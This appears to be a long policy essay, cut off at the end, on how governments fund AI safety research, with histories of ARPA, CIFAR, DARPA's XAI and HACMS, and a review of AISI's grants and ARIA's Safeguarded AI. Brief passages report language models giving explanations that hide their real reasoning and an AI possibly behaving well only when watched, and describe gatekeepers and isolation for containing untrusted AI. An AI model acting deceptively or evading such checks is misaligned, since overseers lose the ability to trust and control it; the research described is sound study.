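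A government can put a value on avoided harm, but it needs to know how far a project reduces the risk. Records of past floods help it estimate this for a flood barrier, but there is no comparable record for the loss of control over an advanced AI system. If such a disaster would cost £1 trillion, ARIA's £59 million programme would pay for itself by reducing the chance of it by about 6 in 100,000. With a reduction of 6 in 10,000, the benefit would be ten times the cost, and with 6 in a million, a tenth of it. A government could not distinguish between these cases using productivity statistics or counts of papers and patents, so it has to rely on the judgement of people who understand the research.

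## Histories of state programmes in computing and AI

Governments have relied on expert judgement to decide what computing work to fund since the 1940s, and historians have recorded how some of those decisions turned out. The best-known programmes covered computing and AI in general. Two later American programmes, one on explaining what AI systems do and one on proving software correct, were closer to AI safety research.

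### ARPA's computing office

In 1962 ARPA, as DARPA was then called, opened an Information Processing Techniques Office under the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider. The Kennedy administration wanted better ways to command and control its forces, but in effect it let Licklider choose the problem to work on. He wanted people to work with computers directly, at a time when most users handed in a stack of punched cards and came back later for the results. He justified his largest project, Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as research on command and control, although, as the National Academies explain, his own goal was much broader.

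ARPA's computing office had $15 million to spend in 1965, far more than other agencies spent on computing research. Most of it went to a few centres such as MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and Project MAC alone received $25 million between 1963 and 1970. The office did not use peer review, and a programme manager had to convince only its head and the director of ARPA. Contracts often ran long enough for a student to finish a doctorate. Licklider said in an interview quoted in Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* that he was just trying to get the best people he could find. Managers then let researchers run the work as they saw fit, according to Leonard Kleinrock, who helped to build ARPA's computer network (Computerworld's *Happy birthday, Sputnik! (Thanks for the Internet)*). This was a much looser programme-manager model than the one with milestones and frequent checks.

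Project MAC developed time-sharing, in which a computer switches between users so quickly that each seems to have the whole machine. MIT already had a small time-sharing system, built with a grant from the National Science Foundation. Project MAC's early results convinced IBM and other manufacturers that they had to offer time-sharing too, and by the mid-1970s almost every mainframe on sale had it. The project also led by accident to Unix. Bell Laboratories, a partner in the project, withdrew in 1969, and two of its researchers, tired of the system's complexity, wrote Unix as a much simpler one. The office that funded Project MAC also paid for the ARPANET, to which the National Academies trace the internet.

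Licklider was right that direct use of computers would matter far beyond the armed forces, but time-sharing itself depended on large computers giving more power per dollar than small ones. In the 1960s a computer that cost twice as much was about four times as powerful. Four groups with $1 million each could pool their money for a machine 16 times as powerful as the one each could buy alone, which gave each group four times the power. Cheap microprocessors later removed this advantage, and people bought their own computers. Much of the research kept its value because interactive programs and networks were just as useful on small machines.

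Telepolis reports that in the 1970s ARPA's director took away the office's autonomy and pressed it to produce military applications.

### The Lighthill report

In Britain, an outsider's assessment of AI research carried great weight. The Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, commissioned it from the mathematician James Lighthill, an expert on fluid flow who had not worked on AI. In his report, *Artificial Intelligence*, he promised only a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion.

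He divided the field into three parts. Automation had brought gains in factories, and computers were helping psychologists and neurologists to study the brain. He was far more dismissive of the work meant to connect the two, which largely consisted of building general-purpose robots. His main technical objection was that the number of possibilities a program has to search multiplies at every step. If a robot can do 30 things at each step, it has 900 possible two-step plans and about 656 billion eight-step plans. A program that could stack toy blocks might therefore be useless in a kitchen.

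*What is science for?* (Agar, 2020), the main history of the episode, shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) connects this with the council's worries about cost. Agar also finds that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems, which made him unlikely to support work on robots with no immediate use. The council published his survey with comments by four scientists, including Donald Michie, who led the robot research at Edinburgh (*Lighthill Report*, by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

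British AI research then shrank sharply, and many people blamed the report. But if the council already wanted to spend less, the report may have justified the cuts more than it caused them. Lighthill was right about the programs of his day but wrong to treat the explosion in the number of possibilities as a lasting obstacle. Later programs learned from examples which possibilities to ignore. Geoffrey Hinton, who studied for his doctorate at Edinburgh in the 1970s, struggled to fund his research in Britain and left for the United States. He later became a leading figure in developing programs that learn.

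### Ten-year plans for thinking machines

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, which was to produce, within ten years, computers that could reason and hold a conversation. The ministry also chose the technical approach, which was to run programs written in formal logic on many processors at once. It paid for a central institute in Tokyo, staffed largely by researchers on loan from the big electronics companies. The institute built parallel computers and languages for programming them, but the companies did not want to sell them. When the project ended, Andrew Pollack reported in The New York Times (1992) that the ministry had spent more than $400 million and was offering the software free to anyone.

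The ministry was right that computers would one day translate and understand speech, and that they would need many processors to do so, but it was wrong to expect logic programs to do the job. Someone has to write the rules for a logic program, and nobody could write enough of them to cover ordinary speech. The programs that eventually worked learned from large collections of recordings and text. The institute had several teams, but they all relied on logic programming, so they tended to fail together.

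Japan's Fifth Generation project alarmed other governments before it had produced anything. Britain replied in 1983 with the five-year Alvey programme, to which the government contributed roughly £200 million of about £350 million and companies the rest. It funded joint projects in chip design, software engineering, human–computer interaction and "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a label that brought AI back into favour a decade after the Lighthill report. Alvey got companies and universities to work together, and some of the research was good, but the British computer industry continued to decline. The programme's planners had treated a shortage of shared research as the industry's main problem, when British firms were also short of customers and capital.

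The United States replied with DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which cost about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman wrote its history in *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA promised the Army a vehicle that could drive itself, the Air Force an automated assistant for pilots and the Navy a system for managing battles. To keep these promises, the planners scheduled advances in chips, then in abilities such as vision, and then in the applications that would use them. The vehicle had to find the road in camera images, and shadows and changes in light easily caused errors. Scheduling could not speed up the vision research, and DARPA gave up on the vehicle in the late 1980s. The money did help to develop parallel computers and train people who later worked on driverless cars.

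### A small bet on neural networks

Hinton and a few others had meanwhile kept working on neural networks, which are made of many simple connected units and learn from examples. He moved to Canada in 1987 with support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit funded mostly by governments. Most AI researchers then lost interest in the approach. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal recalled having to pressure his students to work on neural networks around 2000, because they expected reviewers to reject their papers (Deep Dojo's *Firsthand history of deep learning*).

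In 2004 Hinton, Bengio and others asked CIFAR to start a research programme. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) gives its aims as understanding how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and building machines that could learn in similar ways. CIFAR had to accept or refuse the request, but it did not specify a product. Mel Silverman, who recommended programmes to CIFAR, was a physician by training, not a computer scientist. He noticed that the others fell silent when Hinton spoke, and he liked their willingness to risk their reputations on a hard problem.

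CIFAR gave the group about $10 million over ten years. Divided among the 15 or so people who came to make their case, that would have been less than $70,000 each a year. This was too little to pay for large laboratories, but the members already had university posts, and the programme brought them together. BloombergQuint's *Apple and Its Rivals Bet Their Futures on These Men’s Dreams* credits CIFAR with encouraging them to share ideas and persist. In 2005 the programme also opened a summer school, which began with 28 participants and has since taught more than 2,700 people.

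The first commercial success came in 2009, when Hinton's students built a speech recogniser that outperformed any that companies had produced. Hemmadi (2023), in *Canada helped lay the foundations for today’s AI boom*, describes how Hinton and a student offered it to the Canadian maker of the BlackBerry phone, which declined. The student then took the method to Google, which built it into its Android phones. In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, after which much of the field adopted neural networks. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, another early member, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Much of the profit went to American companies, as Nelson's theory of basic research would predict.

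CIFAR backed the right researchers and the right approach to machine learning, but its programme did less to explain the brain. The methods also needed things its small budget could not provide, especially huge sets of labelled images and the fast chips that companies had developed for video games.

Silverman and Lighthill were both outsiders judging AI, but their mistakes would have had very different consequences. If neural networks had failed, CIFAR would have lost about $1 million a year. In Britain, a researcher whom the research council refused had few other places to ask for money.

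### Explaining what an AI system has done

By the mid-2010s neural networks worked well, but even their developers often could not tell why a network gave a particular answer. DARPA planned its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. DARPA defined the problem from the user's point of view and left the methods open. A briefing by the programme's manager, David Gunning, listed what users should be able to find out, including why a system had done one thing and not another, when it would fail and how to correct it (*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning, 2017).

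*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes eleven teams of developers, mostly at universities, that built systems that could explain themselves and designed ways to present the explanations. A further group studied the psychology of explanation. The developers tested their systems on people. In a typical study, some participants saw only an AI system's answer, while others also saw an explanation, such as a heat map of the parts of a photograph that had most influenced the answer. The researchers then compared how well the two groups predicted the system's mistakes or used it to do a task.

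Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) found in their retrospective, *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*, that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations did not always improve users' performance. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and when the task was hard enough for people to need help. Those that took too much effort to understand could make users do worse. No single type of explanation suited every kind of user.

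An explanation that people like may be false. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues took trained image networks and replaced what they had learned with random numbers. Some popular explanation methods still produced almost the same heat maps, so those maps could not have shown what the network had learned. Researchers who ask users only whether they trust a system more would count such a map as a success.

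Researchers then needed to explain the output of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A heat map can show which part of a photograph made a network answer "dog", but it does little to explain why a chatbot gave a page of advice. Chatbots also give fluent explanations of their own answers, which can be wrong. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified their choice without mentioning the pattern.

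Research on the inner workings of neural networks adapted better to newer systems. An MIT group funded by DARPA's programme identified single units in image networks that responded to things such as trees or doors, and one of its members, David Bau, went on to study where language models store facts. DARPA saw early that people would need to understand AI systems, but most of its teams designed explanations for systems that companies soon stopped regarding as the most advanced.

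### Software that a hired team could not break

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) had an unusually clear test of success. Hackers had shown that they could take over cars and other machines through software errors. In *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems*, DARPA asked for software that was functionally correct and had suitable safety and security properties. It also chose the approach, formal verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification.

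Before work on its HACMS programme began, DARPA gave a team of professional hackers six weeks to attack the programme's vehicles, with full access to the designs and source code. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the hackers found serious weaknesses in all of them. They could take control of a small quadcopter in flight and crash its operator's computer. They could also have crashed an unmanned Boeing helicopter, or sent it wherever they liked.

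The programme had three 18-month phases. DARPA paid universities, an Australian public laboratory, and companies including Boeing, Galois and Rockwell Collins. In the first phase, these teams rewrote much of the quadcopter's software and proved, among other things, that it would ignore any command without the right credentials. The hackers again had six weeks and full access, but this time they could not break in.

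In the second phase the researchers made the test harder by putting ordinary, unverified camera software on the same computer as the critical code. A small verified program called seL4 kept the two apart. The hackers received full control of the camera's side and attacked from there while the quadcopter flew. They destroyed the camera software but could not affect the flight. In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its main mission computer. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the pilot did not have to touch the controls.

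People who ran the programme or built its software wrote both accounts, and DARPA paid both the hackers and the defenders. But the hackers had succeeded before the changes, with the same access and the same six weeks, so they probably did not fail later for lack of skill. However, the test excluded attackers who could touch the vehicle, assumed that the hardware was sound and did not count radio jamming. A proof also depends on its assumptions, and CompCert, a verified program for translating code into machine instructions, had bugs in the parts that its proof did not cover.

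The proofs also took a lot of work. The core of seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code and needed about 480,000 lines of proof. Writing the code took two person-years and proving it correct took 11, plus nine to improve the tools. HACMS avoided most of this work because researchers at public institutes in Australia and France had already done the uncertain part by building seL4 and CompCert. Fisher and colleagues write that those two projects were crucial to DARPA's decision to fund the programme at all.

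DARPA was right that the approach was ready. It originally planned to start from scratch, but the most useful result was arguably a way to protect existing machines by isolating their critical parts. Boeing's own engineers, who were not experts in proof, did most of the work on the helicopter. Adoption by the rest of the armed forces was less certain. Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale* reports that Congress responded to the success by ordering the Defense Department to study the methods, but the order did not require anyone to use them.

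A funder could adapt HACMS's method of isolation to AI by asking for verified software that limits what an untrusted AI system can reach, just as seL4 confined the camera. But HACMS does not show how to prove that an AI model itself is safe, because nobody can write a precise specification of harmless advice. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Britain's ARIA cites HACMS as a precedent for its Safeguarded AI programme.

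### Famous cases and forgotten ones

Histories like these are a poor guide to how often a way of funding works, because writers choose programmes because of how they turned out. The National Academies, for example, describe programmes that had a profound influence on the computer industry. That suits a history of computing but can mislead a funder. Suppose a country runs 400 programmes with loose goals, of which 2 per cent become famous successes, and 100 with precise goals, of which 4 per cent do. Historians will have eight successes with loose goals to write about and only four with precise ones, although programmes with precise goals succeeded twice as often. Writers also cover famous disappointments, such as the Fifth Generation, but they leave out the many programmes that produced a few decent papers and ended quietly.

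Nobody can observe what would have happened without the money either. A 1974 discussion with Larry Roberts, a former head of ARPA's computing office, quoted by Telepolis, includes the claim that American computing would never have grown as it did without the agency. That may be true, but other agencies were also paying for computers, and companies had their own reasons to improve them. Neural networks might have succeeded without CIFAR a few years later, once the chips and data were available. Nor can anyone know what British research might have followed a more favourable report than Lighthill's.

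This objection badly weakens the most popular lesson from ARPA and CIFAR, that a state should find brilliant people and leave them alone. Other funders presumably backed people who seemed just as brilliant and got little in return. The cases also do not support a simple rule against a state choosing the research approach, since CIFAR and HACMS each chose one and succeeded, although the Fifth Generation chose one and failed.

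A more durable pattern is that large programmes tended to succeed when they built on something that already worked. Project MAC began after MIT had a working time-sharing system, and HACMS began after seL4 and CompCert. By contrast, the Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing had deadlines for abilities that nobody had yet demonstrated, even on a small scale. The Moon landing also fits, if Kantor is right that NASA mostly combined existing ideas. This pattern draws on failures as well as successes, and an official can check for a working prototype when a programme starts.

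The pattern rests on about five cases, and historians may have forgotten programmes that started with a good prototype and failed anyway. DARPA could test it by listing every programme it began in a given decade, such as the 1990s. One group of experts would judge from the original documents whether the central idea already worked when each programme began, and another would judge the results without seeing the first group's answers. If the pattern held, a state would have good reason to set deadlines for research on monitoring AI systems, where prototypes exist, and to avoid them for research on eliciting latent knowledge.

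Some conclusions need only one or two cases, so the choice of cases matters less. HACMS alone shows that a state can sometimes specify a technical result in advance and get it. The Lighthill report shows that respected experts can reject a field that later succeeds, and the Fifth Generation project shows that they can commit a country to an approach that does not succeed. These histories cannot show how common either mistake is, but because both happen, a state takes a needless risk if it lets one adviser or institute decide which safety research survives.

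## The United Kingdom's grants and its Safeguarded AI programme

Two public bodies in Britain pay outside researchers to work on AI safety. AISI invites proposals and selects among them with the help of reviewers, while ARIA leaves the choice to a programme manager, whom it calls a programme director.

### Twenty grants for the systems around AI

AISI's first scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, opened in October 2024. It focused on the hospitals, markets and public services that have begun to use AI models, more than on the models themselves. Researchers could apply for up to £200,000 to work on risks such as deepfakes, misinformation and cyber-attacks, according to the government's launch announcement, *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*.

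AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes how 20 projects were chosen from over 300 applications. Two parts of UKRI ran the assessment. More than 150 outside reviewers cut the applications to 82, an expert panel judged those on merit and likely impact, and AISI made the final choice. The awards totalled at most £4 million, yet the process used more than seven outside reviewers for every award made.

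One of the 20 teams, at Oxford, is studying whether AI agents that operate a computer can be certified as safe. Carl Macrae at Nottingham is working out how to investigate and learn from accidents involving AI. Other projects deal with the use of AI in courts, telecom networks and local government. AI companies have little reason to pay for such work, and foundations worried about the loss of control over advanced AI would probably have passed over much of it. Public funding may therefore make more difference here than in alignment research, where private money is more plentiful.

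### How the Alignment Project chose

AISI's second scheme, the Challenge Fund, closed on 1 August 2025, according to the government notice site Contracts Finder (2025). Two days earlier, AISI had opened a larger fund, the Alignment Project, which offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million from a total of just over £15 million. Universities, charities, start-ups and independent teams from any country could apply.

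The first form, described in AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, allowed 500 words on the problem and the proposed solution, 500 on the timetable and 200 on the budget, with links to five earlier pieces of work. Applications closed on 10 September, and AISI promised in *How to apply* to give an answer by 17 September. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, so its staff would have had to assess about 115 a day, including the weekend, to meet that date.

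AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and planned to give each finalist four weeks with a research sponsor, twice as long as the Challenge Fund gave. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. The sponsors had no seat on the final panel, so they could not vote for projects they had helped to write. AISI meant to decide by 19 November 2025. It announced the 60 winners in 2026, though it may have told them earlier.

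AISI pays grants monthly in arrears, as with the Challenge Fund, so a start-up with a £450,000 grant over 18 months would usually have to cover the first month's £25,000 itself.

| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Alignment Project, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 (about 27%) | 101 (about 13%) |
| Awards | 20 | 60 |
| Share of the shortlist that won | 24% | 59% |
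| Share of all applicants that won | Under 7% | About 7% |
| Largest award | £200,000 | £1 million |

Applicants had about the same chance of an award in both schemes, but the Alignment Project made most of its rejections at the first stage, which saved a good deal of time. If the short form takes three days and a full proposal takes 20, the 800 applicants, including the 101 finalists, would have spent about 74 days per award. If all 800 had written full proposals, they would have spent 267 days per award.

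The saving has a drawback, because a quick reading of 1,200 words can miss a lot. Suppose the score from such a reading has a correlation of 0.6 with a proposal's true quality, and both follow a bell curve. A screen that keeps one proposal in eight would then reject about half of the best 60. Many of their replacements would also be good, so the overall loss of quality would be smaller than this suggests. The greater worry is that the screen may reject risky proposals in particular, since the European Research Council's bias against applicants with a record of risky work arose mainly at a similar first stage. One of AISI's five criteria rewarded originality, but others rewarded a feasible plan, tangible outputs and a team with a track record.

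Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, wrote on social media that he and the institute's alignment team had reviewed the 800 applications. Outside experts judged only the proposals that remained after this review, and the alignment team was also to advise the finalists. Although the call was open, a small group inside AISI had much of the influence of a programme manager. This may have improved the choices, because the group understood the subject, but an approach that AISI's researchers thought hopeless would seldom have reached an outside reviewer.

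Irving thought about 100 of the proposals were very promising and estimated the funding shortfall at £13–17 million. New partners then contributed another £12 million, but 41 finalists received no funding. If Irving's estimate covered all 100 proposals, he expected them to cost about £300,000 each, whereas the 60 winners shared £27 million, an average of up to £450,000 each. Either the projects grew while applicants developed them, or later reviewers rejected some proposals that had looked promising. Irving's estimate suggests that alignment research was then shorter of money than of good proposals, although he gave it while asking for donations.

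### Three of the sixty projects

The winners come from mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives three of them as examples.

LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building what it calls Scientist AI. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, so that it will pursue no aims of its own and be less likely to deceive anyone. The system also tracks where its information came from, to help it tell fact from opinion. The readable exchange is useful only if it reflects what the system is really doing, and Turpin and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that it does.

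The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how rules and information affect people's behaviour, and are applying the same theory to AI systems. Part of their project concerns memory. Developers can build an AI system that forgets last week's conversation, which an employer cannot make a worker do. This allows forms of control that economists studying human institutions never had to consider. For example, a system that cannot remember earlier tests may find it harder to learn to behave well only when someone is watching. Bergemann and Morris can start with tools they already have, so the pivot penalty should be small for them.

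Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Training is like letting a ball roll through hills towards low ground. With an ordinary optimiser, the ball slows as if by friction and settles in a valley that nobody can predict. Silverstein and a colleague designed a method that conserves energy, so the ball keeps moving and the share of time it spends in each place is predictable. If the method works on large models, developers might be able to steer training towards solutions that make the model behave as intended.

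The Stanford project will also test whether a change to the design of language models makes them faster to train and improves their performance. Any AI company would want those gains, so capability spillover is a real possibility. None of the fund's five criteria covers this risk. AISI could have asked applicants how much their work might strengthen AI systems in general, and whether they would publish the parts that might do so.

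AISI's staff check each team's final report against the agreed outcomes. The guidance does not commit AISI to publishing these reports, though applicants had to explain how they would share their findings. Publishing the reports would cost very little and would help most where a project failed, since journals rarely publish failures and the next team may otherwise repeat the same experiment.

### Company money in a public fund

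The Alignment Project has 16 funders, including government bodies in three countries, several philanthropic organisations, and four companies that develop or sell AI (Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI). AISI's announcement gives an amount only for OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the £27 million came from taxpayers.

OpenAI said it would not influence the selection, but the rules did not require this. AISI's published procedure allowed each funder to score applications by its own criteria and attach its own terms to a grant. OpenAI probably had little chance to do so in the first round, because Irving was still looking for money after his team had read the applications. Funders would have more opportunity to influence a later round, because they would know which projects their money had supported before and AISI would know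 which companies it hoped would pay again.

The fund's subject limits the conflict of interest. It pays for methods of preventing or controlling misbehaviour by AI systems, and companies can use these methods in their own products. Research meant to show that a particular product should be delayed would have been hard to fit within the call. Company money is fairly harmless in such a fund, provided that the state alone pays for the research that companies would rather not see. In Britain, AISI does much of that research with its own staff. But it relies on companies to let it test their models before release, and they could use this to put pressure on the institute even if they didn't fund it.

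As a simple safeguard, companies could pay into a common pool before a call opens, with every contribution made public and no right to score proposals. Some companies might then give less. AISI would lose up to a fifth of the fund if OpenAI withdrew, but that loss would be tolerable because people would not have to simply trust that the selection was fair.

Free access to models raises the same problem on a larger scale. CNA reports that in October 2026 the government announced £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and that OpenAI and Anthropic promised the wider biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Credits cost a company less than their list price if it has spare computing capacity, and they tie the laboratory to the products of two firms whose models AISI is supposed to judge.

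### Money for testing instead of a second round

When the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the 60 winners, it said that applications for the next round would open in the summer. By August 2026 it had closed the fund and thought it was unlikely to run a similar one that year, although it expected to offer further grants to academics. It gave no reason on the fund's website.

By then several of the people who ran the fund had left or were leaving. Irving and other members of the alignment team joined researchers from Timaeus, a small non-profit, to found Resolution, which hopes to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million of the grant is certain and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing it needs. At the October 2026 exchange rate, the full grant is worth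 about £120 million, more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project.

Nobody has shown that the departures caused the change of plan, but they illustrate how much a public fund can depend on a few specialists. AISI had offered its grantees regular advice from the alignment team, and each departure makes that harder to provide. The move may benefit the field as a whole, since Resolution has more money for theory than AISI ever had and will pass a little of it on to others. But Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers are scarce and that its own hiring may worsen the shortage.

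In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million. Two days earlier, governments and companies had taken down websites because AI models had found serious flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) assigns the money to testing new AI systems, research and technical standards, and does not mention grants to outside researchers. AISI could still award some, but a university group that narrowly missed the first round cannot count on them.

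Other parts of the package do offer money to outsiders, mainly to companies selling products. They include a £25 million challenge fund for firms working on AI and cyber security, and a scheme to buy new products for health care and AI security. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the trade association techUK, reports that techUK had asked for a bigger budget for AISI and more procurement, and was pleased to get both. A respected public tester makes companies' products easier to sell, so their support for AISI is not a reason to distrust it, though it does suggest that they expect to find its results acceptable.

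There are good arguments for spending the money inside AISI, whose staff can test unreleased models, keep dangerous findings private, and change course without renegotiating a grant. But most of the alignment fund's 60 projects needed none of this, because a proof or an economic model does not depend on secret access. If in-house work replaces such grants, AISI alone will decide which alignment ideas the British state supports, apart from those ARIA funds.

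### ARIA's first plan

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme started in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027. Its first director, David Dalrymple, set out his plan in early 2024. According to *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan that Ammann wrote as director in May 2026, the original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in dangerous settings under mathematical guarantees of safety. The demonstration would then help persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

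A power grid shows how a gatekeeper could work. Engineers first write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification, such as keeping the chance of a blackout below 1 in 1,000. An AI system then designs a program to control the grid and supplies a certificate, a mathematical argument that the program meets the specification. A small, trusted checker examines the certificate, and the program may run only if the certificate is valid. Nobody has to trust the AI system, because a false certificate would fail the check.

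One kind of certificate is a function V that gives every state of the grid a number. V must meet three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every state that counts as a blackout.
- From any other state, the average value of V after the next step is no higher than its value now.

If V is 0.001 at the start, the chance of a blackout ever occurring is at most 1 in 1,000. The argument treats each run of the grid as ending at its first blackout. The third condition then keeps the average of V at or below 0.001, however long the grid runs. If the chance of a blackout were 2 in 1,000, the runs that ended in one, where V is at least 1, would alone bring the average to at least 0.002, which the third condition rules out. Finding such a function for a real grid is very hard, but checking one is often much easier, so the search is well suited to an AI system.

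The certificate proves something only about the engineers' model of the grid. If they forgot that ice can bring down power lines, the proof would still be valid, but ice could cause a blackout. Ammann accepts that trust then depends on the specification and the assumptions, and part of the programme aims to help people examine them.

Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas. The first, scaffolding, covered the languages and software for writing models and checking proofs. The second, machine learning, covered training AI systems to use that software. In the third, teams would try out the results in real applications.

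### The £18 million that ARIA did not award

In June 2025 ARIA invited bids for the main part of the machine-learning work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) offered £18 million to one team or organisation, almost a third of the programme's £59 million. ARIA stopped the selection in November, before choosing anyone.

Dalrymple described the decision in an interview that ARIA published that month. Over the previous year, each new model from the leading companies had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that commercial models would soon be able to do much of what the team was supposed to develop, and that ARIA would probably reject all the bids. It had not occurred to him that he could stop so close to the deadline. When he mentioned his doubts to two colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and so did the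 chief executive when they called him.

The decision took a few conversations, whereas a research council would probably have needed a committee paper. But it wasted the effort of any team that had already recruited partners and planned several years' work to bid for the £18 million. ARIA could compensate shortlisted bidders when it cancels a call. This would cost little compared with the money saved, and would make good teams more willing to bid next time.

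### The plan of May 2026

Ammann, who had been the programme's technical specialist, became its director and moved the £18 million to the tools. Her plan is based on the observation that AI systems now write software much faster than people can check it. She cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working without help, rewrote a 16,000-line program for biologists, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. ARIA now wants AI systems to produce proofs along with the software, so that people no longer have to read every line.

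The programme has two technical areas instead of three. The tooling area includes theory, databases that many AI agents can use at once, ways for people to direct and audit the agents, and social questions such as who decides what risk is acceptable. By May 2026 ARIA had committed all the money for this area. It still had some to give out for the applications area, and Ammann was considering whether to hold another funding call in 2027.

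The first application is cybersecurity. DARPA's HACMS programme is the precedent, but the effort of verification grows quickly with the size of the software. If AI systems can write most of the proofs, verification could become practical for much larger programs. For a first demonstration, Dalrymple favoured a verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power stations, water systems and air traffic control now use. Success would be fairly easy to recognise, since ARIA could hire hackers to attack the firewall, as DARPA did in HACMS.

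ARIA will give the tools away, and Dalrymple expects AI companies to use them to train new models. A proof checker is useful for training because a model cannot easily cheat it. A program can pass ordinary tests and still be wrong, because they cover only some cases, whereas a proof has to cover every case. Models that are better at proofs would then make the tools more useful. Dalrymple calls this a win for both sides, but it is also capability spillover, because a model that learns to reason more rigorously about programs is likely to become a better programmer overall, including at finding weaknesses to attack. Companies already train models on mathematical proofs, so ARIA may add little to this, but they would still get a training tool at public expense.

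### Good steering or a bad first bet

One argument for the cancellation is that ARIA stopped before anyone depended on the money, which Congress had failed to do with the Clinch River reactor. ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) presents the change as learning from early results, and ARIA's chairman writes that directors need the freedom to stop projects and move the money.

A plan that was later cancelled may also have been sensible when it was made. Suppose that in early 2024 there was an even chance that companies would soon supply the missing abilities for free, and that a specialised team would produce benefits, worth £40 million, only if they did not. Paying the team £18 million immediately would bring an average net gain of £2 million. Waiting, and paying only if the companies had not delivered, would bring an average of £11 million. With these invented figures, ARIA would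 do better to plan for the team but hold back the money, even though it would cancel the plan half the time.

ARIA can be criticised for not seeing the change coming. Dalrymple described a trend over four or five models, all of which beat his expectations. If his forecasts had been as likely to be too high as too low, and their errors unrelated, the chance of five forecasts all being too low would have been 1 in 32. The errors were surely related, since each model builds on earlier ones, but that was a reason to correct the forecast after the second or third surprise. ARIA instead opened the £18 million call in June 2025, more than halfway through the year that Dalrymple was describing.

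The sum, about $24 million, also looks small for a contest with the AI industry. OpenAI spends that much on computing roughly every four hours, based on its president's figure for 2026. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the ARIA team would have adapted existing models, which is far cheaper than building them. Even so, when a state pays for abilities that companies badly want for themselves, the companies will often get there first. It was doubtful from the beginning that public money would produce machine-learning work that companies would not have done anyway, but no company had the same reason to pay for the mathematical languages and checking tools.

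Stopping the selection was therefore probably right, and opening it in June 2025 was probably a mistake, though it cost taxpayers little. The programme's change of goal is harder to judge. In November 2025 ARIA said it still believed in the original vision. Six months later Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme would focus on making society more resilient. Improvements in AI models do not explain that part of the change. A verified firewall would be valuable protection against attackers, but it would not stop a company from releasing a powerful AI system without a gatekeeper. A director who can change the goal as well as the method can nearly always report success at something, so an agency that gives its directors this freedom should keep a public record of which goals they abandoned and why.

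The new plan also depends on companies in a way the old one did not, because ARIA no longer has its own team to train models and needs commercial ones to operate its tools. Resolution, which faces the same difficulty, expects that some of the most advanced models will not be widely available until long after they are developed. Another open question, according to Ammann, is whether the models will remain reliable enough to help with this work as they become more capable.

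ARIA could settle part of the argument before the programme ends by publishing the list of abilities the £18 million team was supposed to develop and asking outside specialists to test whether commercial models have them. If the models can write specifications and find certificates for a system as complicated as a power grid, Dalrymple's November 2025 forecast was sound. If they can write ordinary software but cannot do this, ARIA will have built a toolkit that nobody can yet use as planned, and the cancelled team might have been worth its cost.

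## Programmes in the United States, Canada, Europe and Asia

Britain's Alignment Project let researchers propose almost any idea that might help with alignment. Most other governments that fund safety research choose the problem themselves, and many want to use the results, for example to equip the armed forces or enforce a law. The United States shows the difference this makes, because it started one safety programme in 2023 and a very different one in 2026, after a change of president.

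### The National Science Foundation's two rounds

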